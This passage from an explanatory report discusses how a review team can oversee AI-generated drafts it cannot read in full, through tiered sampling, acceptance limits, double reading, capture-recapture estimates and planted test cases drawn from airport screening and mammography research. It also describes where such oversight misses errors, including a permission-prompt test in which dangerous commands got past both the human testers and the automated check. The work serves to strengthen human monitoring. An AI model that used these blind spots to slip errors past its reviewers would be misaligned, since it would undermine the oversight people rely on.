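In this example, the checker flags about 0.9% of the drafts, and the formula corrects that to 0.5%. The formula needs a hit rate that applies to this pile. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a hit rate measured on the riskiest drafts is probably too high for the safest ones.

### Dividing the sample between risk classes

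Tiered sampling means checking different fractions of different risk classes. Suppose the 400 unread drafts consist of 100 borderline ones, with an expected error rate of 1.4%, and 300 that look very safe, with an expected rate of 0.2%. To estimate the total number of errors as precisely as possible, the team can use a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It makes each class's share of the sample proportional to

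number of items in the class × √(p(1 − p))

For a sample of 40, this gives 19 borderline drafts and 21 very safe ones. The team then has to weight the errors it finds, because each error in the borderline sample represents about five among all borderline drafts, while each error in the very safe sample represents about 14 among all very safe drafts.

The rule relies on guesses about the error rates, and the guess for the safest class is the most likely to be badly wrong. If managers assumed that this class contained no errors, the formula would give it no sample, and they would never discover their mistake. The safest class therefore needs a minimum share whatever the formula gives. A computer should pick those drafts at random. If reviewers choose drafts that look suspicious, they may find more errors, but the team can't use the result to estimate the error rate among the rest.

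To read 40 of the safest drafts a day, the team has to skip 40 of the 600 riskiest. If those 40 had the average error rate for the 600, the team would catch about 0.9 fewer errors a day overall. The real loss should be smaller, because the team would skip the lowest-ranked of the 600.

### When a bad sample should trigger a full review

Factories faced the same problem with goods they could not inspect one by one. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out rules for acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests part of a batch and accepts the rest if that part has no more than a set number of defects. Otherwise, the factory inspects the whole batch or sends it back.

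Suppose the example team samples 100 of the 2,000 drafts it leaves unread in a week. The table shows how often different limits would trigger a full review, assuming the checker finds every error in the sample.

| True error rate | Trigger at 1 error | Trigger at 2 errors | Trigger at 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (as expected) | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| 2% | 87% | 60% | 32% |
| 5% | 99% | 96% | 88% |

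Reviewing all 2,000 would take the whole team more than three full days. If a single error triggered that review, the team would have to do it in about two weeks out of five, even if the AI were performing as expected. Waiting for two errors cuts the false triggers to about one week in 11, but the team would then miss a fourfold rise in the error rate 40% of the time, or 52% of the time if the checker catches only 80% of errors.

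Reviewing every failed batch in full also lets factories limit the average number of errors that get through. If the team sampled 100 of the 400 drafts each day and read the other 300 whenever it found an error, an average of no more than about one error a day would get through, however bad the AI became, because more batches would fail and be read in full. But even at the expected error rate, this would take about 655 of the team's 1,800 minutes a day, and an overloaded team doesn't have that time.

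Such a team needs a first response that takes less work. It can draw a second sample before deciding, or search only for drafts that share the cause of the error, such as the same policy clause. If the cause is still active, the team can stop releasing that type of draft unread. A single error that could seriously hurt someone may justify a full review regardless of the limit.

A factory keeps the batch in its warehouse until the inspector has finished, but the team's unread drafts may already have taken effect by then. If nobody can undo the decisions, the team has to hold the batch until it has read the sample.

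### What a second reader adds

Teams can also recheck a sample of the items that reviewers have approved. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of errors catch 96% between them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and accepts half of the items on that basis, the pair catches only 88%. A second reviewer who receives only approved items, as in the 10% recheck of negative smears, can infer the first verdict even if it is hidden. Mixing in some items that the first reviewer rejected prevents this.

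Two readers tend to miss the same errors even if they never communicate. Suppose each catches 98% of the easy errors and 62% of the hard ones, and that there are equal numbers of both. Each still catches 80% overall, but together they catch 93%.

Published accounts of experiments on rare targets differ on how much a second searcher helps. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites experiments from 2007 in which a pair missed no fewer targets than its better member did alone. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites the same experiments as evidence that double reading helps. Both could be right, since a pair can do better than its members' average without beating its better member. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) describes a laboratory mammogram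 task in which pairs missed significantly fewer cancers than people working alone.

They also describe an experiment in which each searcher looked for a different type of target, and the group missed fewer targets than when everyone looked for everything. A review team could have one person check the figures and another check the policy. Only one person would still be checking for each type of error, but that person would have less to look for.

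According to Chen and Howe, the screening service Breast Screen Victoria sends a mammogram to a third radiologist when the first two disagree. If each radiologist independently catches 80% of cancers, this procedure catches about 90%. It misses some cancers that one of the first two caught, because the third radiologist sometimes sides with the one who missed them. But the third radiologist can also overrule many false alarms.

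When a team has unread items, a second reading takes time that could go to a first reading. A first reading catches 80 of every 100 errors, while a second catches at best another 16. The second reading is the better use of time only if the item already read is at least five times as likely to be wrong as the unread one, or an error in it would do at least five times as much harm.

### Estimating the errors that both readers missed

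Two readers who work blind also provide an estimate of what neither of them found. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by catching and marking some, then seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. If one reader finds a errors, the other finds b, and m errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is

a × b/m

Suppose two readers each find 80 errors, and 64 are on both lists. The estimated total is 80 × 80/64, or 100. Together the readers found 96, so they probably missed four. The first reader found 64 of the 80 errors the second reader found, which gives the first reader an estimated hit rate of 80%.

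The method assumes that each reader is no more likely to find an error the other found than one the other missed. Shared blind spots break this assumption. With the mixture of easy and hard errors, about 67 of the 100 would be on both lists. The formula would then give an estimate of two or three missed errors, when the readers had actually missed seven. Errors that neither reader could recognise don't affect the lists. If the second reader copies the first, the lists match and the estimate of missed errors is zero.

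Anthropic's test of permission prompts, which included 1,053 dangerous commands, shows how large this bias can be. The human testers refused 143 of them, and the automated check blocked 937, including 137 that the testers also refused. The formula gives a total of 978, which implies that 35 commands got past both, but the actual number was 110. The estimate is therefore best used as a minimum, unless the readers deliberately looked for different things, in which case the overlap will be small and the estimate may be too high.

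### Threat images at airports

Planted test cases avoid the problem of the unknown total because whoever planted the errors knows how many there are. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to earlier discussions of radar operators and industrial inspectors, which Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

Airports plant test cases using a system called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), explain that the system adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the pictures of 1% to 4% of real bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The system records each screener's hit rate, and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a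 threshold.

A few planted items can't measure one person's hit rate precisely. With 100 of them, a measured hit rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Comparing people is harder, because some get more difficult images than others. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years, and measured how reliably the scores separated good screeners from poor ones. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between people and the rest from chance.

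| Reliability | Suitable use | Planted images needed per screener, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | First indication, or comparing groups | 125 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about an individual | 214 |
| 0.9 | Decisions about an individual, ideally | 481 |

The numbers follow a standard formula for how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × old reliability/(1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

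At this airport, the number needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 to 189 over the four years, as hit rates rose and the screeners' scores became more alike. The screeners may have improved, or learned to recognise the images. Each of the two libraries held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate nears 90%. An earlier paper, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommends pooling results and using a large library that represents what screeners are supposed to find.

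If each member of the example team received five planted drafts a day, 4% of the daily budget, the team would have 100 results in four days, enough for a rough team average. One reviewer would take about five weeks to reach 125 results and almost five months to reach 481, assuming reviewers differ from one another about as much as the screeners did.

Planted images seem to measure a real skill. The same airport sent people through security with hidden weapons and imitation threats, and Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these covert tests with the screeners' scores on the planted images. The odds of catching the hidden item were almost 50% higher for a screener whose score was one standard deviation above average, which would raise the detection rate from the average of 79% to about 85%. But screeners caught a smaller share of the hidden items than of the planted images,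 so planted cases are better for comparing people, or one period with another, than for estimating how many real threats get through.

The system also could not measure false alarms. Screeners reject many real bags for good reasons, such as large bottles of liquid, and the records did not separate these rejections from mistakes. A review team can measure its own false alarms by planting some drafts that it knows are sound.

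### Whether planted cases improve detection

Planted cases might sustain attention as well as measure it, because they make errors less rare. The best-known attempt, in the 2007 experiments, used bursts of frequent targets. As Chen and Howe describe it, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. Between stretches of these, they searched ten blocks of 40 images in which half had a target and they received feedback. They missed no more of the rare targets than of the frequent ones, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (the ability to tell images with a target from those without) stayed about the same.

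Two later studies, with cytologists and newly trained airport screeners, found that bursts increased both sensitivity and willingness to report a target. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners' improvement continued into the next set of bags, where threats were rare again. Chen and Howe warn that the effect fades within a few dozen images, so one morning burst would probably not help a reviewer through all 120 drafts.

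Another experiment mixed the extra targets into the whole session instead. Student volunteers searched for a target that appeared in 4% of images. In one condition, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target, so 44% of all the images they searched had one. Reviewers then checked the images that person had flagged.

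In the first experiment, where the target was a letter T, the extra targets probably increased hits, but the evidence for better sensitivity was weak. In the second, the target was a blurred disc that resembled a tumour. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with double reading. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. Only seven pairs of searchers took part in each experiment, so a moderate difference in sensitivity in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

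*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the 2026 study, had better results. In its first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback to 250 ordinary searches increased hits on the ordinary targets and left false alarms unchanged. In later experiments, people looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was of one kind, people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target planted more often, which may explain this.

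Much of the disagreement may arise because letters are easy to recognize. Hardly anyone mistakes an L for a T after looking at it directly, so people can become more willing to report targets without raising false alarms. A blurred disc leaves more room for doubt, as do most decisions about whether a medical claim or a code change is acceptable. In review work, planted errors are therefore likely to increase both hits and false alarms. If the example team's hit rate on its riskiest 600 drafts rose from 80% to 90% and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 1.5%, it would catch about two more errors a day and wrongly reject about six more sound drafts.

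Feedback may matter less than the planted targets themselves. In the 2026 study's last experiment, planted targets improved detection even without feedback, but only for the kind of target planted most often. With feedback, detection of the other kind also improved slightly. Feedback after every search makes people stricter, but Caruso and colleagues explain that feedback given only during bursts has the opposite effect, because people then estimate how common targets are from the bursts, when targets are common.

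### The cost to an overloaded team

Each planted draft takes the place of a real one. In the last probe experiment, people found 69% of the ordinary targets without tests and 74% when a quarter of their searches were tests. But over 200 searches, they would have found about 27 real targets without tests and only about 22 with them, because 50 of the searches would have been tests.

If a team plants a share s of the items it reviews, its hit rate has to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s) to make up for the lost reviews of real items. At 4%, a hit rate of 80% would have to reach 83%, or somewhat less if the planted drafts replace only the lowest-ranked real ones. None of these experiments planted targets as sparsely as airports do, so it is uncertain whether 4% is enough to improve detection. The 2026 study cites research in which airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats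 than airports that had not, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. An overstretched team has a stronger reason to plant a few drafts to measure detection than to plant many to improve it.

### Recognisable fakes and reviewers' trust

Planted cases lose much of their value if reviewers can recognise them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport. By their ratings, 34% of such images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. A screener could get a good score by learning to spot the flaws. The bonus scheme that Yin and colleagues proposed would fail in the same way.

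Real errors from the past, like the mammograms that Evans and colleagues planted in a hospital's ordinary work, are harder to recognise than invented ones. But old errors test only for problems that somebody has already found. The experimenters found no benefit for the letter they never planted. This suggests that a narrow set of planted errors could even draw attention away from new kinds of error, so the team should keep adding errors from its random samples.

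The system must also remove every planted draft before it takes effect, even if the reviewer approved it, so that a missed test doesn't become a real wrong decision.

Managers don't need to hide the programme itself from reviewers. The airport's screeners knew they were being tested, and Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the extra targets because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. Reviewers have more reason to object if managers punish them for missing a few planted errors, which is thin evidence. Someone who catches 80% of errors will still miss at least two of five planted errors about a quarter of the time. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which gives them a reason to hunt for fakes or flag anything doubtful.

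Managers could also try to make reviewers more careful by exaggerating how much they miss. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of the cancers in a set of mammograms and that most people missed 20%. These volunteers missed fewer cancers than a group that received no feedback, but they raised more false alarms and were no better at telling cancer from normal tissue. When the researchers gave false figures for both kinds of error, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. Reviewers who discovered such a deception at work would have good reason to doubt later figures about their performance, even accurate ones.
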